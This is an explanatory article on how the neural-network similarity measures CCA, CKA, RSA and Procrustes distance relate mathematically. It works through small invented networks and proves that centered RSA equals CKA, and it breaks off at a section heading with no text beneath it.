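# How CCA, CKA, RSA and Procrustes distance are mathematically related

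## The four measures and the activations they compare

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA) and Procrustes distance measure how similarly two neural networks respond to the same inputs. Machine-learning researchers use them to compare the layers of artificial networks, for instance two copies of one architecture trained from different random initial weights. Neuroscientists use them to compare brain areas and species, and to test artificial networks as models of the brain. The methods share much of their mathematics, although they come from different fields and their formulas look different.

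### From activations to matrices

A neural network passes each input through layers of units called neurons, and every neuron outputs a number, its activation. Recording N neurons of one layer while the network processes M stimuli (images, sentences, sounds) gives a table with M rows and N columns, the representation matrix. X is the matrix of one network and Y that of the other. Take two invented networks, A with two neurons and B with three, and four pictures:

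| Stimulus | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| mouse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| truck | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| bicycle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Neuron A1 separates animals from vehicles, and A2 separates large things from small ones less strongly. Network B has the opposite emphasis, since B1 separates strongly by size and B2 separates animals from vehicles only weakly. B3 has the same activation for every input.

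We can't compare X and Y by subtracting one from the other, because one matrix has two columns and the other three. Equal widths would not help much, since the numbering of neurons is arbitrary and nothing pairs A1 with B1. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network whose columns have been shuffled. Intuitively it is still the same network, yet the difference between the original and the shuffled matrix is almost never zero. For example, listing A2 before A1 puts network A at a distance of 6.9 from itself, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

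Comparisons usually begin with mean-centering, which subtracts each column's average from its entries so that only differences between stimuli remain. The rows of network A become (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). The rows of network B become (2, 1, 0), (−2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0) and (−2, −1, 0). In matrix notation, centering multiplies the table on the left by C = I − 11ᵀ/M, where I is the identity matrix and 11ᵀ is an M by M matrix of ones. From here on, X and Y are the centered matrices.

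Two further tables describe pairs of stimuli within one network. The kernel matrix is K = XXᵀ, where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns exchanged. To get the entry for a pair of stimuli, multiply each neuron's responses to the two stimuli and add up the products. The corresponding entry of the representational dissimilarity matrix, or RDM, is the distance between the network's responses to the two stimuli. The kernel matrix determines the RDM, because the squared distance between stimuli i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. In the example, every diagonal entry of both kernel matrices is 5, and the other entries are as follows.

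| Pair | Kernel, A | Kernel, B | Squared distance, A | Squared distance, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| elephant, mouse | 3 | −3 | 4 | 16 |
| elephant, truck | −3 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| elephant, bicycle | −5 | −5 | 20 | 20 |
| mouse, truck | −5 | −5 | 20 | 20 |
| mouse, bicycle | −3 | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| truck, bicycle | 3 | −3 | 4 | 16 |

Each row of a kernel matrix built from centered activations sums to zero (for the elephant in network A, 5 + 3 − 3 − 5 = 0), but the rows of an RDM do not. Centering an RDM, or any other table of stimulus pairs, means multiplying it by C on both sides, which makes each row sum to zero.

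The cross-covariance matrix XᵀY relates neurons instead of stimuli. It has a row for each neuron of A and a column for each neuron of B, and each entry is the sum over all stimuli of the product of the two neurons' centered activations. Covariance is usually also divided by the number of stimuli, or by one less than that number. In the example, the entries for A1 with B2 and for A2 with B1 are both 8, and the other four are 0.

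### Singular values, eigenvalues and two norms

Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes the vector's direction and length. In two dimensions, the vectors of length one form a circle, and multiplying them all by a matrix turns the circle into an ellipse. The singular values of the matrix are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. The same holds for spheres and ellipsoids in more dimensions. The example matrix X has singular values 4 and 2. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so X has rank 2.

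An eigenvalue of a square matrix is the factor by which the matrix scales a vector that it keeps on the same line. The nonzero eigenvalues of K = XXᵀ are the squared singular values of X, and the full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum. The principal components of a representation are perpendicular directions in the space of its neurons, ordered by the variance of the responses along them. Dividing the eigenvalues of K by the number of stimuli gives these variances. Network A has an eigenvalue of 16 for the animal–vehicle direction and 4 for the size direction.

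A norm measures the size of a matrix as a single number. The Frobenius norm, ‖·‖_F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The nuclear norm, ‖·‖∗, is the sum of the singular values. In the example, XᵀY has singular values 8 and 8, so its Frobenius norm is 11.3 and its nuclear norm is 16. A matrix with singular values 11.3 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm but a nuclear norm of only 11.3. The nuclear norm therefore gives more weight to overlap that is spread over several directions than the Frobenius norm does.

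### Definitions

Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between two kernel matrices, each read as one long list of numbers:

CKA(X, Y) = tr(K_X K_Y) / (‖K_X‖_F ‖K_Y‖_F)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two example networks get 128/272, or 0.47. The formula comes from work on kernel methods. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed using it to compare neural networks. They also tried a kernel in which similarity falls off exponentially with squared distance, got similar results in most experiments, and used the linear kernel by default. The linear formula is still in use, for example in *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting during training. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) prints it with both norms in the denominator squared. This must be a mistake,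 because a network's score with itself would then depend on the scale of its activations instead of being 1.

RSA measures whether pairs of stimuli that lie far apart in one network also lie far apart in the other:

RSA(X, Y) = s(v(D_X), v(D_Y))

D_X and D_Y are the two RDMs, v lists the M(M−1)/2 entries below the diagonal, and s is a score for comparing two lists. The user chooses both the distance and the score. Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who introduced RSA in neuroscience in 2008, based the RDM on the Pearson correlation between two responses and compared RDMs by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries. Others use Euclidean distance, or Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how neurons vary together. The result depends heavily on these choices. With the squared distances in the table above, the score for the example networks is 0.50 using Spearman correlation,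 −0.04 using Pearson correlation, and 0.79 using the plain cosine between the lists.

CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in X and a weighted sum of the neurons in Y that correlate with each other as strongly as possible over the stimuli. That correlation is the first canonical correlation. The search then continues for further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, until the narrower network has no more to offer. An equivalent procedure starts by whitening each representation, which means rescaling it so that all its principal components have equal variance. In symbols, X̃ = X(XᵀX)^(−1/2). The canonical correlations ρ₁, ρ₂, … are then the singular values of X̃ᵀỸ, and users average them, or their squares, into one score:

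mean CCA = ‖X̃ᵀỸ‖∗ / N  and  mean squared CCA = ‖X̃ᵀỸ‖_F² / N

where N is the number of neurons in the narrower network. Whitening removes the difference in emphasis between the two example networks, so both scores are 1 (after dropping B3, which has no variance to rescale). In practice components with tiny variance make CCA unstable. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) therefore first discards the smallest principal components, usually keeping enough to account for 99% of the variance. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to the canonical directions closest to the original activations.

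Procrustes distance is the distance that remains between two representations after the best rotation or reflection of one onto the other:

P(X, Y) = min ‖X − YQ‖_F, over all matrices Q with QᵀQ = I

If the widths differ, one can append columns of zeros to the narrower matrix. For the example networks, the best Q exchanges B1 and B2. A difference of 1 then remains in each of eight cells, so the Procrustes distance is √8, or about 2.8. Unlike the other three measures, Procrustes is a distance, so 0 means a perfect match. The closely related Riemannian shape distance is the angle between the two aligned matrices, which here is about 37 degrees (its cosine is 0.8). Both distances satisfy the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C never exceeds the distance from A to B plus that from B to C), which clustering methods often rely on. Williams and colleagues note that the usual scores based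 on CCA, RSA and CKA do not satisfy it.

### Which changes leave the scores alone

One pair of networks scored 0.47 on CKA, a perfect 1 on CCA, and anywhere from −0.04 to 0.79 on RSA. Much of the spread arises because the measures are sensitive to different changes in the activations. The table shows how four changes to one network's activations affect each measure. "Shift" means adding a constant to each neuron's activations. RSA here uses Euclidean distances and a Pearson or Spearman correlation.

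| Change | Linear CKA | RSA | CCA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | same | same | same | same |
| Rotation or reflection | same | same | same | same |
| Uniform scaling | same | same | same | differs |
| Any invertible linear map | differs | differs | same | differs |

Reordering the neurons is a special case of rotation and reflection, so all four measures give the same result however the neurons are numbered. The entries for Procrustes distance and RSA depend on convention. Procrustes distance is unaffected by shifts only because its definition here includes centering. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), evaluates it without centering and so lists it as sensitive to shifts. RSA in its original form, which uses correlation inside the RDM, can change under rotation, though the survey's tables disagree with each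 other on this point. For example, the centered responses of network A to the elephant and the mouse, (2, 1) and (2, −1), have a correlation of 1 across the two neurons, and rotating both by 45 degrees changes the correlation to −1.

Researchers disagree about whether a measure should be unaffected by every invertible linear map. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that it should, because the next layer of a network can undo any such map. If A is the map, replacing the activations X by XA and the next layer's weights W by A⁻¹W leaves the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues object on two grounds. One is a theorem that when two layers each have at least as many neurons as there are stimuli, and their matrices have full rank, some invertible map always turns one matrix into the other. A score with this invariance therefore cannot tell the layers apart. Centering the data lowers the threshold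 by one neuron. In the example above, four centered stimuli allow only three independent columns, so any two layers with three independent neurons would have perfect canonical correlations.

The other objection is that scale carries information. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns first along the directions of largest variance, at least in linear models, and networks that Kornblith and colleagues trained from different starting weights on the CIFAR-10 images developed similar large principal components. A score that ignores scale is the same whether two networks match only in their large components or only in their small ones. The argument from training is not an objection to ignoring rotations, because rotating a linear model's inputs does not affect the course of training. For the example networks, the CCA score of 1 is appropriate if all that matters is whether animal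 and size can be read out linearly, while CKA and Procrustes distance also reflect the different prominence the two networks give these features.

### Fitting a map or comparing tables

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, divide existing measures into two broad kinds. The first, which includes CCA, Procrustes distance and linear regression, fits a map between the neurons of the two networks and scores the result. Linear regression is asymmetric, since predicting network Y's activations from network X's generally gives a different score than predicting X's from Y's. The second kind, which includes RSA and CKA, compares stimulus-by-stimulus tables without matching neurons, and rotating the activations does not change these tables. Harvey and colleagues have the impression that researchers tend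 to develop a personal preference for one approach.

The distinction between comparing neurons and comparing stimuli is not strict, because linear CKA can be described either way. Its usual formula contains only tables of stimuli, but in 2021 Williams and colleagues described it as a search for linear correspondences between neurons. That description is defensible because the numerator of CKA also equals ‖XᵀY‖_F², which is computed from pairs of neurons. In the example, both calculations of the numerator give 128.

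### A crowded field and three kinds of unification

The survey by Klabunde and colleagues lists more than thirty measures of representational similarity, and most of the tests it reviews compared only a few of them. Researchers are still adding more. *The Confidence Score* (2026) proposes a kernel-based measure, and *RL's Razor* describes a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of stimuli that are near neighbors in both networks. Some measures differ only in name. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is the same as the RV coefficient, published in 1976, and Tucker's congruence coefficient, from 1951. Mean squared CCA is also Yanai's GCD measure, and some statistics packages report the sum of the squared canonical correlations as Pillai's trace. Williams and colleagues complained that without a common framework, it is unclear how to choose among the methods or how to use their outputs.

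Claims to have unified two measures can mean different things. The strongest is exact equality, where two formulas give the same number for every pair of representations. Harvey and colleagues proved that Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the two kernel matrices. RSA and CKA also give the same value under suitable centering. When two formulas are equal, the choice between them affects only computing time and rounding. An equality that needs a fixed conversion, such as taking the cosine of an angle, is nearly as good, because the conversion cannot change which networks count as closest.

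Two measures may instead belong to one family, meaning that a single formula with an adjustable parameter gives both. Williams and colleagues built one by whitening the activations partially. They multiply the centered X by αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2), treat Y likewise, and take the angle between the results after the best rotation. At α = 1 nothing is whitened, and the angle is the Riemannian shape distance. At α = 0 the whitening is complete, and the cosine of the angle is the mean canonical correlation. For the example networks, the cosine is 0.8 at α = 1 and 1 at α = 0. Measures in the same family differ only in the value of the parameter, but they can still give different values on the same data.

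The weakest kind of relationship between two measures is an inequality, which limits the values one score can take once the other is known. Harvey and colleagues derived such limits between CKA and the cosine of the Riemannian shape distance, and judged the relationship to be rather loose. When the limits are wide, two measures can rank the same networks in opposite orders without violating them.

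## How centering makes RSA and CKA the same measure

RSA compares matrices of distances (RDMs), usually without centering them, while linear CKA compares centered kernel matrices. Williams (2024) showed in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* that once RSA includes the centering step, using distances instead of kernels does not change the score. For linear CKA, the equality requires squared Euclidean distances in the RDMs and a cosine as the score for comparing them. A conference abstract, *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), gives a shorter account.

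### The proof

The abstract omits the algebra for lack of space, but it takes only a few lines. It starts from the earlier formula for squared distances:

Dᵢⱼ = Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ

Let d be the column of diagonal entries K₁₁, K₂₂, …, and let 1 be a column of M ones. The table d1ᵀ has Kᵢᵢ all the way along row i, and 1dᵀ has Kⱼⱼ all the way down column j. The whole RDM is therefore

D = d1ᵀ + 1dᵀ − 2K

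Centering multiplies D on both sides by C = I − 11ᵀ/M. Since 1ᵀ1 = M, multiplying C by the column of ones gives C1 = 1 − 1 = 0, and likewise 1ᵀC = 0. The first two terms each contain one of these products, so they vanish:

CDC = Cd(1ᵀC) + (C1)dᵀC − 2CKC = −2CKC

The centered RDM is the centered kernel matrix times −2. Multiplying both kernel matrices by −2 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the cosine by 4, so the score stays the same. Centered RSA therefore equals CKA for every pair of representations. With the linear kernel and centered activations, K is already centered, so CDC is −2K.

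The papers contain two misprints in the formula for squared distance, neither of which affects the theorems. The abstract at one point gives the squared distance between responses x and x′ as xᵀx + xᵀx′ − 2xᵀx′, where the second term should be x′ᵀx′. Harvey and colleagues print Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − Kᵢⱼ², where the last term should be 2Kᵢⱼ. For the elephant and the mouse in network A, their version gives 5 + 5 − 9 = 1, while the true squared distance is 5 + 5 − 6 = 4.

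The identity also covers comparisons that don't divide by the norms. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) uses Williams's proposition to show that the Frobenius distance between two centered kernel matrices is proportional to the distance between the two centered RDMs. Williams also points out that existing bounds on how many stimuli CKA needs for an accurate estimate apply to centered RSA, and that statistical tests developed for RSA can be used for CKA.

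### An example with three stimuli

Without centering, the scores can be far apart. Suppose each network has a single neuron and processes three stimuli. The first neuron's activations are x = (−1, 0, 1) and the second's are y = (1, −2, 1), both already centered. The squared distances are:

| Pair of stimuli | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 9 |

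With one neuron per network, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two neurons. Here xᵀy = −1 + 0 + 1 = 0, so CKA is 0, and by the proof, centered RSA is also 0. The plain cosine between the two columns of distances is 18 / (√18 × √162) = 1/3. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between these columns are both −1, because the pair farthest apart in the first network coincides in the second.

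The abstract has a similar example with two-dimensional responses, and Williams remarks that no arrangement of three points in the plane can bring the uncentered cosine below 1/3. This limit follows from Heron's formula. If a, b and c are the squared side lengths of a triangle, then (a + b + c)² − 2(a² + b² + c²) is 16 times its squared area, and so cannot be negative. The vector (a, b, c) is therefore at most 35.3 degrees from the direction (1, 1, 1). Two such vectors are at most 70.5 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 1/3. A vector is 35.3 degrees from (1, 1, 1) only when the area is zero, which means the three points lie on a line, as they do in both networks here.

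### Why Pearson correlation does not center an RDM

Pearson correlation subtracts a single number, the average distance, from every entry in the list before it takes a cosine. Centering instead adjusts the entry for each pair i, j separately, subtracting the averages of row i and column j and adding back the average of the whole table. In the first network of the example, Pearson turns the distances 1, 4 and 1 into −1, 2 and −1. The entries for stimulus 2 then sum to −2, whereas centering would make them sum to 0.

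RSA and CKA also differ in how they treat the diagonal of the RDM. RSA leaves it out because the distance from a stimulus to itself is 0. Centering makes the diagonal entries nonzero, and CKA includes them in the cosine. With the linear kernel, entry i becomes −2 times the squared distance of stimulus i from the average response. In the example, the off-diagonal entries of the two centered RDMs contribute −8 to the numerator and the diagonal entries contribute +8, so CKA is 0.

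The four pictures from the first section show the effect of the diagonal on its own. In both networks, all four are equally far from the average response, so every row of each RDM averages 10. Centering therefore only subtracts 10 from every entry, including the diagonal. A Pearson correlation over all 16 entries gives the CKA value of 0.47, whereas a Pearson correlation over the six pairs gives −0.04. With the three stimuli, where the row averages differ, including the diagonal changes the Pearson score from −1 to −0.2 but does not bring it to 0.

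*Contravariance Theory* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a more general setting. It compares versions of RSA and CKA that ignore scale and redundant features. When two networks agree almost perfectly, their remaining differences lower the two scores by amounts within fixed factors of each other. When the networks differ more, the scores can diverge, because RSA discards the diagonal of the similarity table and CKA does not. The choice between the uncentered and centered versions therefore matters least for networks that are almost identical.

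### Nonlinear kernels

The proof works for any similarity matrix K, as long as D follows from K by the formula above. With a nonlinear kernel, centering the activations does not center K, so multiplying by C is essential.

The kernel that Kornblith and colleagues tried besides the linear one is the Gaussian or RBF (radial basis function) kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²). The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Every stimulus has similarity 1 with itself, so the corresponding dissimilarity is

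D̃ᵢⱼ = 2 − 2k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The squared distance between two responses in the Gaussian kernel's feature space is 0 for identical responses, rises with their original distance and levels off at 2. CKA with the Gaussian kernel therefore equals centered RSA on an RDM in which large distances have become nearly equal.

In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2023) had proposed transforming RDMs similarly, in a method they called topological RSA. Their transform sets every distance below a lower threshold l to 0 and every distance above an upper threshold u to 1, and scales distances in between linearly. They reason that noise makes differences among small distances unreliable, and that differences among large distances may not matter much because two stimuli that a network already separates perfectly become no easier to tell apart if they move farther away.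 In simulations and brain-imaging data, they found that the transformed RDMs were robust to noise and individual differences, and still distinguished network layers and brain regions.

Williams concludes that nonlinear CKA is equivalent to a form of topological RSA with centering. Lin and Kriegeskorte allow other increasing curves in place of the straight line, and the Gaussian curve is a natural candidate. It compresses small distances somewhat, because at short range D̃ is close to the squared distance divided by σ². But the equivalence doesn't cover all of topological RSA, because some of their transforms don't correspond to any valid kernel. In the first network above, the unsquared distances are 1, 1 and 2. With l = 1 and u = 2, the transformed distances are 0 between stimuli 1 and 2, 0 between 2 and 3, and 1 between 1 and 3. No set of points has these distances, so no positive definite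 kernel (one whose entries are inner products of some set of vectors) can produce them.

At large bandwidths, Gaussian CKA turns into linear CKA. Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proved this using the first terms of the exponential series. When σ is large,

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) ≈ 1 − Dᵢⱼ / 2σ²

where D is the table of squared distances. Centering removes the constant 1 and leaves −CDC / 2σ², which equals CKC / σ² for the linear kernel K. The factor 1/σ² cancels in the cosine, and the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². For the three stimuli, with σ in units of each network's median distance, Gaussian CKA is 0.26 at σ = 1 and 0.016 at σ = 4, on its way to the linear value of 0.

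The limit fails without centering because the constant 1 then dominates the table. Alvarez gives an example with two stimuli in which the uncentered linear score is 3/√14, about 0.80, while the uncentered Gaussian score is 1 at every bandwidth.

How large σ must be depends on the data. Alvarez defines the eccentricity ρ of a representation as its largest distance divided by its median distance, takes the higher value of the two representations, and proves that the error is at most a constant times (ρ/σ)² once σ is at least ρ/2. The experiments compared hidden layers of small networks trained on 12 public data sets, with 50 training runs for each data set and network width. The gap between Gaussian and linear CKA shrank as 1/σ², as predicted, and this began at larger bandwidths for data sets with higher eccentricity (the correlation was 0.85). For several classification data sets, the relative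 difference exceeded 20% when σ was a quarter of the median distance or less, and it passed 70% on one set of DNA sequences. On most of the regression data sets it stayed fairly small at every bandwidth. A Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth well above ρ therefore takes longer to compute than a linear one and gives nearly the same CKA. *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (2026) traces the role of eccentricity to the geometry of the space in which the Gaussian kernel is an inner product.

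### Earlier forms of the identity

Alvarez's proof includes the equality of RSA and CKA as an intermediate step, although Alvarez doesn't mention RSA. A lemma and a corollary show that CKA computed from −Dᵢⱼ/2, which Alvarez treats as a "pseudo-kernel", is identical to linear CKA. Williams and colleagues had called RSA and CKA closely related in 2021, without stating that they are equal.

Statisticians had found the identity even earlier, while studying tests of independence, which check whether two sets of measurements are related in any way. One family of tests uses the distance covariance, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov defined in 2007 from the pairwise distances within each set. Machine-learning researchers had developed another family around the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the numerator of CKA up to a factor that depends on the sample size. The two looked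 similar, but in 2009 researchers in both fields still considered the connection an open question.

Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2012), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, settled it. If a kernel k and a dissimilarity ρ satisfy

ρ(z, z′) = k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′)

for each set of measurements, then the distance covariance is exactly 4 times HSIC. The 4 is the product of the two factors of −2 in the derivation above, and the terms k(z, z) and k(z′, z′) drop out for the same reason as before. They also characterized the dissimilarities that have such a kernel. The condition, called negative type, is that Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼρ(zᵢ, zⱼ) is never positive for any weights αᵢ that sum to zero. It holds exactly when ρ is a squared distance in some space, possibly one of infinitely many dimensions. Williams acknowledges that the result for RSA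 and CKA is essentially the same as theirs, and claims only that neuroscientists and deep-learning researchers had overlooked or underappreciated the connection.

A related identity needs no centering but makes a stronger assumption. Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, measure the disagreement between two networks by the average of (D_X − D_Y)² over pairs of stimuli, where D_X and D_Y are squared distances. They assume that every response vector has length 1, so that D = 2 − 2K, and that both kernels have the same norm C. Subtracting one RDM from the other cancels the constant 2 and leaves 2(K_Y − K_X). Squaring and averaging then gives

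average of (D_X − D_Y)² = 8C²(1 − A)

where A is the uncentered kernel alignment, the cosine between the two kernel matrices before centering. (They print 8C, which would be right if C were the squared norm.) Under these assumptions, a smaller disagreement between distances always means a higher alignment.

The four pictures satisfy the assumptions apart from an overall scale, since every squared length is 5 and both kernel matrices have a squared norm of 272. The squared differences between their RDMs, summed over all entries, come to 1,152, which equals 8 × 272 × (1 − 128/272). Real activations usually vary in length from stimulus to stimulus, so the diagonal terms Kᵢᵢ and Kⱼⱼ no longer cancel, and centering removes them.

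### What the equality leaves out

Many published RSA scores come from other distances or other ways of comparing RDMs. The consequences differ from case to case.

- *Unsquared Euclidean distance.* Sejdinovic and colleagues show that ‖x − x′‖^q has a matching kernel for every power q above 0 and up to 2. Centered RSA with plain distances (q = 1) is therefore a CKA score, but with the kernel ½(‖x‖ + ‖x′‖ − ‖x − x′‖) instead of the linear one. Statisticians know this score as the squared distance correlation. For the three stimuli it is 0.32, although linear CKA is 0. The higher value is reasonable, because the second neuron's activation is an exact function of the first's (y = 3x² − 2), and linear CKA misses the relationship because it isn't linear.

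- *Correlation distance.* Many studies define the dissimilarity of two responses as 1 minus their correlation across neurons. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, lists it as an option. This equals half the squared Euclidean distance after each response has been shifted to average zero across neurons and scaled to length 1. Centered RSA with correlation distance therefore equals linear CKA on the rescaled responses, and generally differs from linear CKA on the original activations.

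- *Rank correlation.* Here the equality fails for good. Squaring the distances leaves a Spearman correlation unchanged, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes. Centering can alter their order, however, and no kernel makes up for the information lost in ranking. Williams sets rank-based scores aside as difficult to analyze mathematically.

The original version of RSA, which Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, is not equal to CKA because it uses correlation distance and Spearman correlation. An RSA score from one paper is comparable to a CKA score from another only if the RSA score was computed by centering the matrices of squared Euclidean distances and taking the cosine between them.

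### Whether RSA should center

CKA has included centering since *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) added it to an earlier, uncentered alignment score. RSA developed separately, and its standard procedure does not center the RDM. Williams argues for centering RDMs because it puts scores on a scale from 0 (least similar) to 1 (most similar). Without centering, two networks whose CKA is 0 can still score 1/3, which Williams considers inflated.

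This is a good argument against the uncentered cosine, but it is weaker against Pearson correlation, which avoids the inflation in another way. Pearson correlation can also be negative, which shows that pairs of stimuli far apart in one network tend to be close together in the other. CKA is never negative, so it cannot show this reversal. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) mentions this limitation after repeating a brain-imaging analysis with both measures. The limitation made little difference to the overall results in that data, where the Pearson-based and CKA scores of the brain regions correlated at 0.91.

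Measurement noise is another reason to keep Pearson correlation. In *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020) point out that noise makes estimated distances too large on average. If it adds the same amount b to every distance between different stimuli, Pearson correlation removes b completely, but centering does not, because the self-distances on the diagonal stay at 0. The centered RDM retains an extra term −bC, which shifts the score unless the user first corrects the distances for noise. The same paper also found that RSA equals linear CKA after a suitable whitening of the distances.

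Williams leaves the question open, deferring a complete analysis and calling for further research into whether centering is desirable.

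## CKA, CCA and linear regression as weighted overlaps of principal components

CKA and centered RSA compare tables of similarities between stimuli, while CCA and linear regression fit maps between neurons. Kornblith and colleagues showed in 2019 that CKA, CCA and linear regression share a formula. All three scores add up the overlaps between the principal components of the two networks, but they differ in how much weight they give to components with large variance.

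### Overlaps between components

Each principal component has a pattern over the stimuli, which lists its response to each stimulus. Let u₁, u₂, … be the patterns of X, scaled to length 1, and let λ₁, λ₂, … be the corresponding eigenvalues of K_X, largest first. Let w₁, w₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, … be the same patterns and eigenvalues for Y. In network A from the first section, the animal–vehicle pattern is (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 with eigenvalue 16, and the size pattern is (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 with eigenvalue 4.

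The overlap between component i of X and component j of Y is

oᵢⱼ = (uᵢᵀwⱼ)²

Both patterns are centered and have length 1, so the overlap is their squared correlation over the stimuli, which ranges from 0 to 1. The overlaps of one component of X with all the components of Y add up to the fraction of the variance in that component's pattern that a weighted sum of Y's neurons can reproduce.

To get CKA in terms of overlaps, write each kernel matrix as a sum with one term per component: K_X = Σᵢ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ and K_Y = Σⱼ μⱼwⱼwⱼᵀ. The trace of uᵢuᵢᵀ times wⱼwⱼᵀ is (uᵢᵀwⱼ)², which is the overlap. The numerator of CKA, tr(K_X K_Y), is therefore the sum of λᵢμⱼoᵢⱼ over all pairs of components, and

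CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼoᵢⱼ / (√Σᵢλᵢ² √Σⱼμⱼ²)

Linear regression fits each neuron of X as a weighted sum of the neurons of Y. R² is the fraction of X's total variance that the fit explains. Component i contributes λᵢ to the total, and the fit recovers the fraction Σⱼ oᵢⱼ of that contribution. So

R²(X from Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢoᵢⱼ / Σᵢλᵢ

For CCA, whitening changes every nonzero eigenvalue to 1 and leaves the patterns as they were. The squared Frobenius norm of X̃ᵀỸ (in covariance form, Σ_XX^(−1/2) Σ_XY Σ_YY^(−1/2), as in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026)) is then the plain sum of the overlaps, so

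mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ oᵢⱼ / N

where N is again the number of neurons in the narrower network. The formulas for CCA and regression assume that no neuron is redundant. Otherwise the rank of the matrix replaces the number of neurons.

| Score | Weight of overlap oᵢⱼ | Divisor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | λᵢμⱼ | √Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ² |
| R², predicting X from Y | λᵢ | Σλᵢ |
| R², predicting Y from X | μⱼ | Σμⱼ |
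| Mean squared CCA | 1 | N |

The mean of the unsquared canonical correlations does not fit into this table, because the overlaps do not determine it. Suppose two networks have two components each and all four overlaps are 1/4. The mean squared CCA is then 0.5. If all four products uᵢᵀwⱼ are +1/2, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. If one of the four is −1/2 instead, both canonical correlations are 0.71, and so is their mean.

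### Four comparisons with network A

Four centered stimuli allow one more pattern perpendicular to the animal–vehicle and size patterns, (1, −1, −1, 1)/2. This pattern, labeled "mixed" in the table below, separates the elephant and the bicycle from the mouse and the truck. Network B is from the first section. E, G and H are additional invented networks with two components each and the same eigenvalues, 16 and 4.

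| Network | Eigenvalue 16 | Eigenvalue 4 | CKA with A | R², predicting A | R², predicted from A | Mean squared CCA with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | size | animal–vehicle | 0.47 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | animal–vehicle | mixed | 0.94 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| G | mixed | size | 0.06 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| H | size | mixed | 0.24 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Networks E, G and H each share exactly one pattern with A, so all three have the same CCA score. CKA ranges from 0.94, where the shared pattern is the largest in both networks, to 0.06, where it is the smallest in both. The size pattern that A and H share is large in H but small in A, so regression gives this pair two different scores. A accounts for most of the variance in H, but H accounts for little of the variance in A.

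CKA and CCA also give different results for which network is most similar to A. The most similar network is B by CCA and regression, but E by CKA. B has both of A's patterns, while E has the same dominant pattern as A but lacks the size pattern.

Insulla and colleagues apply the same decomposition to a single target function, which is equivalent to Y having one neuron. The neuron's CKA with network A is 4/√272, or 0.24, if it signals size, and 0.97 if it signals animal versus vehicle. Regression from A predicts the neuron perfectly in both cases.

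### When CKA reaches 1

CCA gives a score of 1 if two networks of the same width have the same set of principal components. CKA gives a score of 1 only if their eigenvalues are also proportional. When the components match one to one and in the same order, each has an overlap of 1 with its match and 0 with the others, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists of eigenvalues.

This makes CKA sensitive to redundant neurons. Suppose a version of network A has four copies of neuron A2 instead of one. The copies carry no new information, but the eigenvalue of the size pattern rises from 4 to 16. CKA between the original and this version is

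(16 × 16 + 4 × 16) / (√272 × √512) = 0.86

*Contravariance Theory* includes a general proof that two networks can agree exactly on their essential features and still have a linear CKA below 1. Scaling or duplicating a feature changes its weight in the kernel matrix, and the shared features don't determine those weights. A version of CKA that removes the weights does reach 1. Whether the drop to 0.86 is a fault depends on whether scale carries information, the question disputed earlier.

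### CCA as CKA on whitened data

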